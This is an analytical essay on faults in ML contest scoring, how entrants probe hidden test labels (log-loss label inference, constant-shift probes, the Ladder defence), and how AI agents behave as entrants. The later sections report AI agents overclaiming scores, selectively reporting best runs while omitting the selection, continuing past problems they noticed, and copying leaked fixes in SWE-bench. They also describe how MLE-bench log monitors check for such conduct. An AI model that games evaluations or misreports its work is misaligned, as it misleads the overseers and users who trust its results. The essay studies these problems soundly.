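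c|p_j| − sign(p_j)·Δ_j

The first term is the same whichever knockdown the prediction is compared with, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on whether the model predicted the direction of each change correctly, with large true changes counting most.

Liu and colleagues tested this by using the effects of 115 knockdowns in another cell line as predictions for the stem cells. The PDS was barely above 0.5, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when they used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of a prediction. Scaling each prediction to the correct overall size left the official score near 0.5, so a team had to overstate the effects to get credit for the information in its predictions.

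They argue that this is a property of the distance and not an artefact of "hacking". That seems right for the PDS alone, because a model with no information about the direction would still score about 0.5 however much it exaggerated the size of the effect. But a prediction ten times too large would mislead a biologist who wants to know how strongly a gene responds.

The MAE should have penalised exaggeration, as it does in the table, but the organisers had capped the penalty, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025), a participant's account. A model with a worse MAE than the baseline got zero for that part of the score, however large its error. Almost every model was already worse than the baseline, so most teams could multiply their predictions without lowering this part of their score.

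Entrants discussed this and other transformations on the contest's Discord forum in the autumn, before the November deadline. According to the same account, transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. Scaling alone should not give random data a good PDS, so the high scores probably came from another transformation or from the differential expression score.

The contest's code also had an error. An entrant's notes, *virtual cell challenge*, describe a misplaced absolute-value operation that made the PDS ignore whether a gene became more or less active. The organisers corrected this during the contest but kept the formula, because Arc thought it would be unfair to change the scoring drastically so late. Arc kept the original prizes and added a Generalist Prize of $100,000, equal to the first prize, for a model that did well more broadly. That prize went to whichever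 of the 50 best final entries had the best average rank across seven metrics.

The earlier Flavours of Physics challenge, held in 2015, used a stricter safeguard. A model could score well there by exploiting differences between simulated and real collisions. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin explain that the organisers therefore compared each model's outputs on simulated and real examples of the same decay, and limited how far the two distributions could differ. Every entry had to stay within that limit, whatever its main score. A similar limit on the MAE would have stopped extreme exaggeration in the Virtual Cell Challenge, although the organisers would have had to set it loosely enough for legitimate models to pass.

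Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced that the final ranking in the next contest, which closed to submissions on 5 November 2026, would be based on six metrics. Arc reasoned that teams judged on a narrow score may optimise the metric "rather than the biology". Using more metrics makes this harder, but doesn't help if they share a weakness. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper on the 2026 contest, notes that common metrics in this field can reward a model for predicting the response that all knockdowns share, and that simple baselines often match elaborate models.

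### Trivial predictions as a test

The random data were a clearer warning than any high score from a serious model could have been. A neural network may do surprisingly well because the task is easy or the network is good. But if a program with no skill, such as one that gives every patient the same answer or answers at random, beats serious models on a large test set, something is wrong with the metric, the code or the data.

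The test also reveals a metric that rewards always answering "normal", and the old anomaly-detection time series in which flagging the last point is usually correct. An empty answer is worth trying too, because it shows how the code treats missing predictions. In the lesion challenge, it would have shown whether a program could raise its score by leaving lesions out.

A related test is to alter a real prediction in a way that adds no information, such as multiplying every number by ten or reordering the images, and check that the score does not improve. Multiplying by ten would have exposed the problem with the PDS, and reordering the images would have exposed the one abhishek reported.

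A trivial prediction can score well even when a metric is computed as intended. Arc expected models to have trouble getting a lower MAE than they would by predicting the average cell, because much of the variation in the measurements is noise. The MAE therefore didn't separate good models from mediocre ones. On the PDS, the same trivial prediction scores no better than guessing. If a model predicts the same effect for every knockdown, its distances to the true effects are the same each time, and each true effect has a different rank among them, so the score averages 0.5.

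Testing the wheat metric with a program that draws no boxes would not have revealed the problem, because such a program scores zero on any photograph containing wheat, whether the organiser averages over images or over collections. Someone had to score real entries both ways and compare the rankings to find the fault.

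## What scores reveal about hidden test data

Entrants can deliberately submit poor predictions to learn about the hidden answers from the scores. This practice, known as probing, is sometimes the only way to find a fault in test data that the organiser never shows, such as labels in the wrong units. It can also reveal the labels themselves.

### Reading labels from a log-loss score

Log loss is especially easy to probe because it depends on exactly how confident each prediction was. Statisticians often express a probability p as its log-odds, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the formula for log loss gives the loss on one example with label y:

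ln(1 + e^v) − y·v

If the label is 0, the second term disappears. If it is 1, the loss is lower by exactly v.

Suppose an entrant gives three examples log-odds of 1, 2 and 4, which are probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982. The first terms add up to 1.313 + 2.127 + 4.018 = 7.458 whatever the labels are, so the score is

[7.458 − (y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃)] / 3

The labels are the binary digits of the sum y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃, so each of the eight possible labellings gives a different whole number from 0 to 7 and therefore a different score.

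| Labels of the three examples | y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.486 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.153 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.819 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.486 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 1.153 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.819 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.486 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.153 |

In a test set of 500 examples, an entrant probing three labels can answer 0.5 for the other 497. Each of those answers adds 0.693 to the total log loss whatever the label, so the eight possible scores are still 1/500, or 0.002, apart. The entrant can distinguish them on a leaderboard that shows three decimal places.

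Platforms usually stop probabilities from getting closer to 0 or 1 than about 10⁻¹⁵, which is a log-odds of 34.5. An entrant who starts at a log-odds of 1 and doubles it for each further example can therefore read only six labels per submission. If scores are reported to five decimal places, the entrant can start at 0.01 instead and read twelve, so 500 labels would take 42 submissions.

In theory, an entrant can work out every label in a test set of any size from the log-loss score of one submission. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) choose p, the predicted probability that a label is 1, so that the odds, p/(1 − p), are a different prime number for each example. The entrant can then calculate from the score the product of the odds of all the examples labelled 1. If the odds for five examples are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the product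 is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, then the second, third and fifth labels are 1. This requires a score with unlimited precision, so in practice an entrant needs several submissions. Aggarwal and colleagues also show that adding a limited amount of random noise to the scores makes the labels harder to work out but does not rule out the attack.

### A perfect score without a model

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried this in a real contest. Intel and MobileODT wanted a program that would sort images of the cervix into three categories to help doctors choose a treatment. In the first stage, Kaggle scored up to five submissions a day on all 512 test images.

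Whitehill tested the code on one image at a time, then moved to batches of four and finally six. Six images with three possible labels each can be labelled in 3⁶ = 729 ways. Whitehill searched for a set of probabilities that would give each labelling a clearly different score, and reused it for every batch. After each submission, a program compared the score with all the possibilities and filled in the six labels. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions. The entry's log loss was 0.00000, and it ranked fourth out of 848 because others had already reached the same score. Whitehill had not trained a model or downloaded the images.

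The second stage used a larger test set, but it included the original 512 images, and the leaderboard still scored only those. Whitehill therefore stayed near the top for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set, and the entry dropped to 225th. Whitehill had assigned a probability of one third to every category on the remaining 75% of the images, which gives an overall log loss of about 0.82. The entry still finished ahead of about 620 others, although some of those teams may have given up after the first stage. Whitehill draws the usual conclusion that organisers should choose winners on fresh data.

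Whitehill also simulated a contest in which the public leaderboard used 512 of 2,048 examples and entrants did not know which. With scores to five decimal places, the attack recovered 93.6% of the labels. It recovered 78.7% with four decimals, 59.4% with three and 47.8% with two. Guessing would get 33%. Rounding scores therefore makes the attack less accurate but doesn't fully protect the labels. Limiting submissions may help more, because the simulated attack needed more than 512 submissions, which would take over 100 days at five a day.

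### Adding a constant to every prediction

To learn only whether the test values are systematically higher than expected, an entrant can use a much simpler probe. If the metric is average absolute error, they add the same constant to every prediction and see whether the score improves.

Suppose that subtracting an entrant's predictions from the true values of five examples gives −5, 10, 20, 30 and 45, so four of the five predictions are too low.

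| Constant added | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 30 | 16 |
| 40 | 22 |

Adding a small constant c to every prediction lowers the error by c times the share of predictions that are too low and raises it by c times the share that are too high. Here 80% are too low and 20% are too high, so adding 10 lowers the error by 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. The error stops falling when half of the predictions are too high, so the best constant is the median of the true values minus the predictions, which is 20.

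The entrant then finds the best constant to add to predictions on held-back training data. If that constant is close to zero but the best constant on the leaderboard is 20, the test values are higher than expected from the training data. This method works just as well when entrants upload code and never see the test examples, since the program only has to add a number to its predictions. The method does not show what caused the shift, which could come from a mistake in the labels or from test examples that are harder to predict.

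### The Open Polymer Challenge

In the Open Polymer Challenge, entrants used this method on test data that the organisers had replaced partway through the contest. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran the contest on Kaggle from 16 June to 15 September 2025. It drew about 2,000 teams and 50,000 submissions, according to their post-competition report, *Open Polymer Challenge* (2025).

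A polymer is a long molecule made of repeating units, as in plastics. Entrants received each polymer's structure as a SMILES string, a standard text format for molecules, and predicted five properties that the organisers had calculated by simulation. These were density, thermal conductivity, the size of the coiled chain, the share of empty space in the material (fractional free volume, or FFV) and the glass transition temperature (Tg), at which a polymer changes from hard and glassy to soft and rubbery. The metric was a weighted average of the absolute errors. Each error was divided by the property's range in the training data, and properties with fewer labels had more weight.

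Some of the test polymers were reused from a collection that had once been public on GitHub. The organisers had taken it down before the contest, but other people had already copied it, and entrants were training on it. The organisers discovered the overlap by matching SMILES strings. They then released the exposed data to everyone and began making new public and private test sets.

During the contest, the organisers assembled 3,000 candidate polymers, about 2,000 of them produced by a generative model, and two research groups simulated them in parallel. One group calculated Tg and FFV, and the other calculated the remaining three properties. Each Tg value takes 2,880 hours of processor time, so the 261 in the final test sets took about 750,000 hours. That probably explains why only 166 of the 1,354 labelled polymers in the private set have a Tg value.

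The new data also had faults. Kelvin and degrees Celsius, which differ by 273, were mixed up in some of the new Tg values. About 20 SMILES strings were valid in older versions of a standard chemistry program but not in newer ones. The group calculating FFV had first used the wrong setting, which gave several values close to zero. The organisers corrected all three errors. A later update to only the private set left its Tg values much higher than those in the training data.

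| Glass transition temperature | Labels | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 511 | 74.0 °C |
| Public test set | 95 | 97.8 °C |
| Private test set | 166 | 169.7 °C |

The kelvin mix-up cannot explain the remaining difference, because the training median is 347 in kelvin, far above the private median.

### Who noticed each problem

The post-competition report credits the organisers with most of the discoveries and does not name any entrant as the first to report a problem.

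| Problem | Who noticed it, by the organisers' account | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test polymers already public | Organisers, by matching SMILES strings | Released the exposed data and made new test sets |
| Kelvin and Celsius mixed up | Organisers, during the first update | Corrected the values |
| SMILES strings invalid in newer software | Organisers, during the first update | Corrected the data |
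| FFV values near zero | No finder named | Recalculated the values |
| Higher Tg in the test sets | Organisers during the second update, and several teams by probing; the order is unclear | Report no correction during the contest |

As in the lesion challenge, entrants may have prompted some of these discoveries, but confirming this would require dated forum posts or messages. On this evidence, none of the five problems clearly counts as found by entrants, although they clearly found the Tg shift on their own.

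Entrants may have found the FFV problem too. Some reported that squaring their FFV predictions improved their score, which the organisers call a coincidence. Every FFV label in the final test sets is above 0.3, and squaring a prediction of 0.36 gives 0.13, so squaring would have made most predictions much worse on those sets. It would have helped while the test data still contained values near zero. If entrants tried it then, they had detected a real fault, even if they did not know what it was.

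### How the top teams corrected for the shift

Tg was easy to probe. An entrant could change the Tg predictions alone, so any change in the score had to come from them. Under the published formula, shifting them all by 10 °C could change the public score by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of a good entry's score.

Schuurmans's *Winning Recipe for Predicting Polymer Properties* explains that the winner, James Day, raised every Tg prediction by 0.5644 times the standard deviation of his predictions. If that standard deviation were 100 °C, each prediction would rise by about 56 °C. Other teams added between 20 and 40 °C. The fourth-placed team trained its model to predict high values, which 85% of labels should fall below, instead of typical ones.

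Accounts differ on where the 0.5644 came from. nk_Enuke, in *Kaggle:Trying to Reproduce the 1st Place NeurIPS Polymer Prediction Solution*, attributes it to a search on held-back training data. This is unlikely, because the training data had no shift to find. The organisers write that such corrections relied heavily on probing the public leaderboard, and Schuurmans shows a plot of the contest score against the size of the correction.

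The correction probably affected the prizes. On the private set, lowering every Tg prediction by 10 °C could worsen a team's score by about 0.003 if its predictions were already too low. That is about the gap between Day's score of 0.0754 and the third-placed team's 0.0782. But a team could do well without any correction. Jung and Choi (2025), who finished ninth with 0.082, describe no correction in *Multi-View Polymer Representations for the Open Polymer Prediction*.

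Their results also show that the public score could be a poor guide to the private one. One of their models, a neural network that works on the graph of atoms and bonds, scored 0.077 on the private set by itself, better than their final entry and about as good as the runner-up's. On the public set it had scored 0.063, worse than four of their other seven models, so they had no obvious reason to submit it alone.

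### Fahrenheit or curve fitting

The runner-up, Ezra, greatly improved their score by converting Tg predictions from Celsius to Fahrenheit, according to nk_Enuke. This raised the suspicion that someone had converted the test labels by mistake.

The improvement alone doesn't show this, because converting to Fahrenheit raises every value above −40 °C and so would help whenever the test labels were higher than the predictions, whatever the reason.

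The organisers reject the Fahrenheit explanation. They looked for a conversion, y = ax + b, that would turn the public Tg values into the private ones by matching their means and standard deviations. The public values have a mean of 102.9 and a standard deviation of 103.7, and the private values 179.8 and 134.9. This gives

a = 134.9 / 103.7 = 1.3

b = 179.8 − 1.3 × 102.9 = 46

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit would need a = 1.8 and b = 32.

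This result doesn't settle whether the private labels are in Fahrenheit, because the public and private sets contain different polymers. It reflects both any unit conversion and real differences between the polymers. If the private labels are in Fahrenheit, converting them to Celsius gives a mean of 82 °C and a standard deviation of 75 °C. The private polymers would then vary less than the public ones, which is possible.

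How likely this is depends on how the organisers divided the polymers. Both sets came from the same 3,000 candidates, but the report does not describe the division as random. If it was random, a true factor of 1.8 would rarely appear as 1.3 by chance, since with so few labels the 95% range around 1.3 is roughly 1.1 to 1.55. The organisers' argument would then be much stronger. But that range excludes a factor of 1, so random division would not explain the data without some other difference between the sets. A mistake that affected only some of the private labels could also produce a factor between 1 and 1.8.

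The medians suggest the opposite. The training median of 74.0 °C is 165 °F, close to the private median of 169.7. But like the organisers' calculation, this compares different polymers, and a single close match could easily be a coincidence.

The simulations also hint that the private labels may be in Fahrenheit. The group that calculated Tg started each polymer at 650 K (377 °C) and cooled it from there. The highest private label is 484.7, which in Celsius would be far above any temperature in the simulation. In Fahrenheit it would equal 251.5 °C, well within the range. But the training set, which is supposed to be in Celsius, also has an impossible-looking label of 472 °C.

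The organisers blame their method of calculating the glass transition temperature (Tg). As a simulated polymer cools, it becomes denser, and the slope of density against temperature changes at Tg. One way to find Tg is to fit a straight line to the data on each side and see where the lines cross, but someone must choose which points belong to each line. To process many polymers automatically, the organisers instead fitted a hyperbola, a smooth curve that approaches a straight line at each end, and took its centre as Tg. The two methods agreed on the few polymers they tested beforehand.

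More thorough checks after the contest showed that fitting a hyperbola often gave a higher Tg than fitting straight lines. The hyperbola's Tg could also depend on the limits the organisers had set for the fit. When the bend is gradual, curves with quite different centres can presumably fit the points almost equally well.

This documented fault may not be the whole explanation, and the organisers attribute only "some of the shifts" to it. They say they used hyperbolas for the public set. If they also used them for the private set, the method could explain why both sets have higher values than the training data, but not why the private median is 72 °C above the public one. Different polymers or different limits on the fit might account for that difference.

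The organisers have released the test data, so anyone can now run a better test by training a model on the original training data, predicting Tg for the private polymers in Celsius, and plotting the labels against the predictions. If all the labels are in Fahrenheit, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1.8 and an intercept of 32. If the fitting method caused the errors, some labels should be far too high and others about right. Predictions tend to be closer to the average than the true values are, which also makes the line steeper, so the test would need the same plot for the public set and for held-back training data as a comparison.

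Polymers with a Tg below −40 °C would be particularly informative, because a conversion to Fahrenheit would lower their values, while the curve-fitting problem mostly raises values. For example, a Tg of −60 °C would become −76. The best evidence would come from polymers whose Tg is already known from another source. About 900 of the 3,000 candidates were real polymers that laboratories had made and tested. If enough of them are in the private set with a Tg label, comparing those labels with published measurements could rule out a conversion or make it very likely.

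To confirm the curve-fitting explanation, someone would need to get the original density curves and fit them both ways. The organisers have published a simulation program, but the group that calculated Tg used different software.

The present evidence does not firmly support either explanation. A Fahrenheit conversion of the whole private set matches the spread of the values poorly, and the fitting problem does not explain most of the difference between the public and private sets.

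### The cost of probing

Entrants in the polymer contest improved their scores by correcting their predictions rather than the labels. If the test labels are wrong, this correction made the winning program less useful, because a chemist who used it as submitted would get a Tg tens of degrees too high.

The adjustment also tied the program to one test set. Adjusting one number to suit 95 public labels is not very risky, and here it also helped on the private set because both sets were shifted in the same direction. Repeated tuning of this kind is riskier, and it probably helps explain why the public leader in the Higgs challenge finished eighth.

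Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises an entrant's public score without using any data. The entrant submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the roughly half that score slightly better than 50% by luck, and takes a majority vote for each example. With 4,000 public labels, 100 random submissions should produce a list that is about 54% correct, and 1,000 submissions one that is about 61% correct. On the private labels, the list will still be right only half the time. The damage seems to be limited in ordinary contests, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle contests.

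Entrants don't always regard probing as cheating. The third-placed entrant in a 2026 contest on predicting sunlight, run on the platform Zindi, wrote a forum post, *A reflection on leaderboard probing and final evaluation* (2026), while the organisers were still reviewing the code. The entrant had found it increasingly hard to explain the top scores by methods that ignored the leaderboard. No rule forbade using the leaderboard and the organisers had given no warning, so the entrant had treated its scores as fair to use, and asked the organisers not to apply new criteria after the deadline. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't make the scores a better measure of who can predict sunlight.

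### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less about the hidden test data. It reports a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It rounds each new score it reports to a multiple of the margin. In this invented example, the margin is 0.01 and lower scores are better.

| Submission | Actual public score | Score the entrant sees |
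|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.362 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.318 | 0.32 |

The entrant cannot tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first, or that the third was worse. This defeats the majority-vote attack, because the attacker no longer knows which random lists did slightly better than chance. A few lists will beat the previous best at the start, but each success makes the next one less likely. Hiding these differences also makes it very hard to read labels from the digits of a log-loss score.

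The Ladder's guarantee limits how far the displayed score can be from the best true performance among an entrant's submissions so far. With n test examples and k submissions, an attacker can push an ordinary leaderboard's error up to about √(k/n), while the Ladder's error is at most about ((log k)/n)^(1/3), leaving out constants. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large but raises the Ladder's limit by only 26%.

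Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and calculates the standard deviation s of the differences. The new score must be better by more than s/√n, where n is the number of examples. If n is 3,600 and only one of the two submissions is right on 4% of them, s is about 0.2 and the margin is 0.2/60, or about 0.0033.

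They tested this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed. In the private top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder would do little harm to honest entrants, although they might have behaved differently if they had seen fewer scores during the contest.

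The guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, calculates that if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many test examples for the same accuracy. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the method by adding randomness. To halve the error, an organiser needs about 5.7 times as many examples with the new version and eight times as many with the original. But few organisers seem to have used the Ladder. In a later version of the paper on log loss, Whitehill (2018) wrote that it could prevent the attack, but knew of no contest that used it.

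The Ladder can make faults in test data harder to find, because it shows only improvements above a certain size. It would not have hidden the polymer shift, since an entrant who added 30 °C to every Tg prediction would still have seen a large improvement. But an entrant who tried several constants would learn nothing from those that made the score worse, and a small shift, or mistakes in a few labels, might never produce an improvement large enough to appear. An organiser who keeps a second test set for the final ranking can show more detailed public scores and ask entrants to report any constant that improves them.

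## AI agents as entrants, and public language-model benchmarks

AI agents now write many contest entries. In an agent, a language model writes, runs and revises code with little human help, so starting a hundred attempts is almost as easy as starting one. This makes n in the detection formula very easy to raise. But copies of one model tend to try the same things, so a hundred runs may be closer to one team working for a long time than to a hundred teams.

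Results on old contests give some idea of how much repeated attempts help. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle contests into a test for agents. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original private leaderboard. The best agent tested, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the contests with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. If its chance had been 16.9% in every contest, eight independent attempts would have won medals in 77%. The actual figure was lower because its successes were concentrated in the contests that suited it. An agent built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, did only as well in six attempts as the o1-preview agent did in one.

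Winning a medal is a different task from finding a fault, but the same pattern seems likely.

### The best claimed score may be the leaky one

Agents are misled by some of the same data leaks as people. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, published in November 2026, for example, compares the score each agent claimed with the score it received. The data was divided into periods called eras, and the value to predict for each era covered 20 days. To estimate its score, an agent had to hold back some eras from training.

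Neighbouring eras have nearly identical inputs and overlapping targets. If eras start five trading days apart, for instance, the 20-day targets of two neighbours share 15 days. An agent that holds back eras at random therefore tests its model on near-copies of the training data. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) reports that in 26 of the 28 runs where agents did this, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above its real one. When the instructions required a gap between the training and held-back eras, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high.

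Several agents built on Anthropic's Opus and Fable models noticed the leak and kept neighbouring eras apart. In seven of the study's settings, the cheaper Sonnet held back random eras in 18 of its 35 runs, compared with 5 runs for Opus and none for Fable. For the price of one Fable run, someone could buy 15 Sonnet runs, about half of which would probably avoid the random split. But an owner who submitted the run with the highest claimed score would almost certainly pick one that used it.

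The contest's practice leaderboard was little help in choosing, since 96% of valid runs scored below zero on it, while 98% scored above zero in all four rounds that counted.

*LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical prediction models, found that choosing inputs by score can select ones that leak the answer. One agent, a simple program with no language model, did this by repeatedly adding whichever input most improved its score on held-back data. On records of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose the length of the stay, procedures and late laboratory results, which a doctor making an early prediction would not yet have. The agents with the highest apparent scores failed the leakage audit. In one setting, the score was 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it (higher is better).

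All four language models in this test used leaking inputs, whether or not their instructions stressed accuracy. The researchers ran these models on their own computers, and the financial study suggests that stronger models would do better.

### Whether anyone hears about the fault

A person who notices a fault can choose to report it. During a trial phase of a radiotherapy contest, a participant asked about a curious result, which was caused by an error in the scoring code. The code was supposed to find the dose that 95% of a region exceeds, but it took the value from the wrong end of a sorted list and found the dose that only 5% exceeds. Grand Challenge's *Another bug fix* notes that the correction was likely to lower scores, including that of the person who had reported the error.

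An agent told to get the best score has no particular reason to report a fault it finds to the organisers. Its owner might, but only after reading enough of the log to learn about the fault, because the agent's summary may leave it out. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, although their logs show that they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. The agents exploited luck rather than a fault in the data, but their reports would have misled readers in much the same way.

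Other evaluations of agents doing research have had similar results. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, tested two open-source systems and found that they used test data during training, chose easier benchmarks, misused metrics and reported results selectively. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight models and found overclaiming in 78.1% of them and "Uncorrected-SelfAware" failures in 82.5%. The latter label suggests that the agent had seen a problem and carried on.

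Agents have one advantage over people as a source of evidence, because they leave logs that someone else can read later. A human contestant who notices a leak and says nothing usually leaves no trace.

### MLE-bench and its checks

MLE-bench uses agents' logs to enforce its rules. An agent must train a model to make the predictions rather than fill them in from memory, and it may not look at other people's solutions. Another language model reads the logs and checks whether the agent wrote its submission by hand, got help from an outside language model, or tried to reach data or code without authorisation. A separate program compares the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions to the same contest. It ignores variable names, so renaming variables does not hide copying. If more than 60% of the code's fingerprints match, MLE-bench disqualifies the entry and a person reviews it.

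Chan and colleagues ran both checks on the entries that won medals. No entry reached the 60% threshold. The log checker flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's entries, roughly 29 out of 200, as written by hand, and human reviewers rejected every flag. The checker therefore raises many false alarms, but these results can't be used to estimate how many violations it would miss, because the reviewers never confirmed one.

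The other worry is that a model may have read the winning solutions during training. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 contests to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was not just reciting solutions, but the result may not hold for later models. They also found that an earlier model, GPT-4, could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset from memory.

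Newer agents can have more direct access to the answers because some draw on libraries of advice compiled from past contests, and some search the web while they work. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), developers typically don't report whether they removed material about the contests used in the test. A medal may be weaker evidence of an agent's ability if the agent had access to the winner's notes.

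The most serious fault that outsiders have reported in MLE-bench is that its hidden test labels can be reconstructed from public data. Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret after a contest, so in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the training data, whose labels were already public. In May 2026, about 19 months after the benchmark appeared, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, showed that an agent with unrestricted internet access could reconstruct the labels and get a perfect score in 74 of the 75 contests. This does not mean that earlier agents had used the weakness, but internet access matters a good deal when interpreting a reported score. Chan and colleagues had asked developers to disclose whether their agents had it.

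MLE-bench provides little evidence about whether agents can find faults in data, because its organisers chose contests with clear instructions, clean data, and training and test sets from the same distribution. This excluded many of the contests in which a careful entrant would have had faults to report.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's post-competition report, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, counts more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in its Parameter Golf contest, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI agents. OpenAI scheduled the contest for 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants built a small language model to predict text from the web. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight high-end processors.

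Entrants submitted their code publicly on GitHub, so anyone could build on the current leader, and both good and bad ideas spread quickly. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same direction. A hundred entries that relied on the same invalid trick might therefore all derive from one entry, whereas in an ordinary contest they might suggest that a hundred teams had independently found a weakness.

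Some of the disputed entries kept training their models during the test. The rules allowed this only if the model was scored on each passage before learning from it, since otherwise it would already have seen the answer. Maine, an entrant who kept an unofficial record of the contest in *Parameter Golf*, notes that the entries organisers closed had often used a forbidden version of this method.

The scoring calculation had another weak point. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and entrants could change how their program divided the text. A loss per token would have favoured some divisions over others, so the contest measured the loss per byte of the original text:

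bits per byte = total loss in bits / number of bytes

A program that overcounts bytes gets a better score without making better predictions. The organisers' simple baseline scored 1.22 (lower is better). If its code had overcounted the bytes by 9%, it would have scored 1.12, the same as the best entry in the contest's experimental track. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of answers for entrants, warns that such errors lead to disqualification and that entrants must prove their count is right. The organisers let entrants change how text is split into tokens, which in effect let them change part of the scoring code.

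OpenAI does not describe a specific error in the scoring code it supplied, or credit an entrant with finding one. Parameter Golf is therefore better evidence that agents can spread faults than that they report them, though some participants built tools to help others check their entries against the rules.

The organisers reproduced every record-setting result themselves, but they received hundreds of submissions on some days and could not inspect them all by hand, so they built an agent to flag suspicious entries for human review. It is uncertain how well such agents work. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between the design of a published experiment and a version with a deliberate flaw, such as leakage. Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer among the newest models, chose the sound design about 66% of the time. It chose correctly in both orders of presentation only 43% of the time,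 compared with 25% for random guessing. A model with this accuracy could help decide which entries a person should read first, but organisers should not rely on it to disqualify anyone.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A public language-model benchmark is much like a contest with no closing date, in which developers compete for publicity rather than prizes. The organiser can fix a fault at any time, but the scores that developers have already published will then be from a different version of the test.

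*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. The researchers ran the project for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. They wanted questions that current models could not answer, so they tested each submission on several models and rejected it if the models did well. After the first release in January 2025, they also offered rewards to people who reported errors.

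That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. It had noticed errors as an entrant, while testing its own agent on them. FutureHouse estimated that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research. The errors had remained for about six months, even after the paid reports. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

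FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. The effect can be surprisingly large, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answers. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to

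50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

If better models correctly answer 95% of the sound questions, the filter leaves fewer than 50 of them, and about half of the exam's answers are wrong. A filter meant to make a benchmark difficult can therefore raise its share of errors, unless someone checks the answers to the questions that remain.

The organisers responded with a review that put the error rate in a similar group of questions at 18%. A stricter rule, closer to FutureHouse's, gave 25%. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an error, since a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. Even 18% is high for a test that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

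Paying people to report errors did not solve the problem, perhaps because few people are qualified to check any one question. A chemist who reads the whole exam may have almost no chance of noticing a mistake in a question about insects.

### Future code in SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real errors in software. Each task gives the agent a report of a problem and a copy of the program from before the developers fixed it. Tests hidden from the agent then check whether its repair works. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had independently reviewed each one.

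In September 2025, outside researchers reported that some of these copies still contained later versions of the program, including the developers' fix. Agents' logs showed that a few had found the fix there and copied it. The fault had probably existed for more than a year. The benchmark's maintainers believed they had removed the later versions. They had also read many logs without noticing the problem, which they said was because only recent models had begun to look for those versions.

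A fault like this can be almost impossible to notice until entrants are skilled enough to exploit it. The absence of exploits by one generation of models is therefore only weak evidence that the next generation won't find any.

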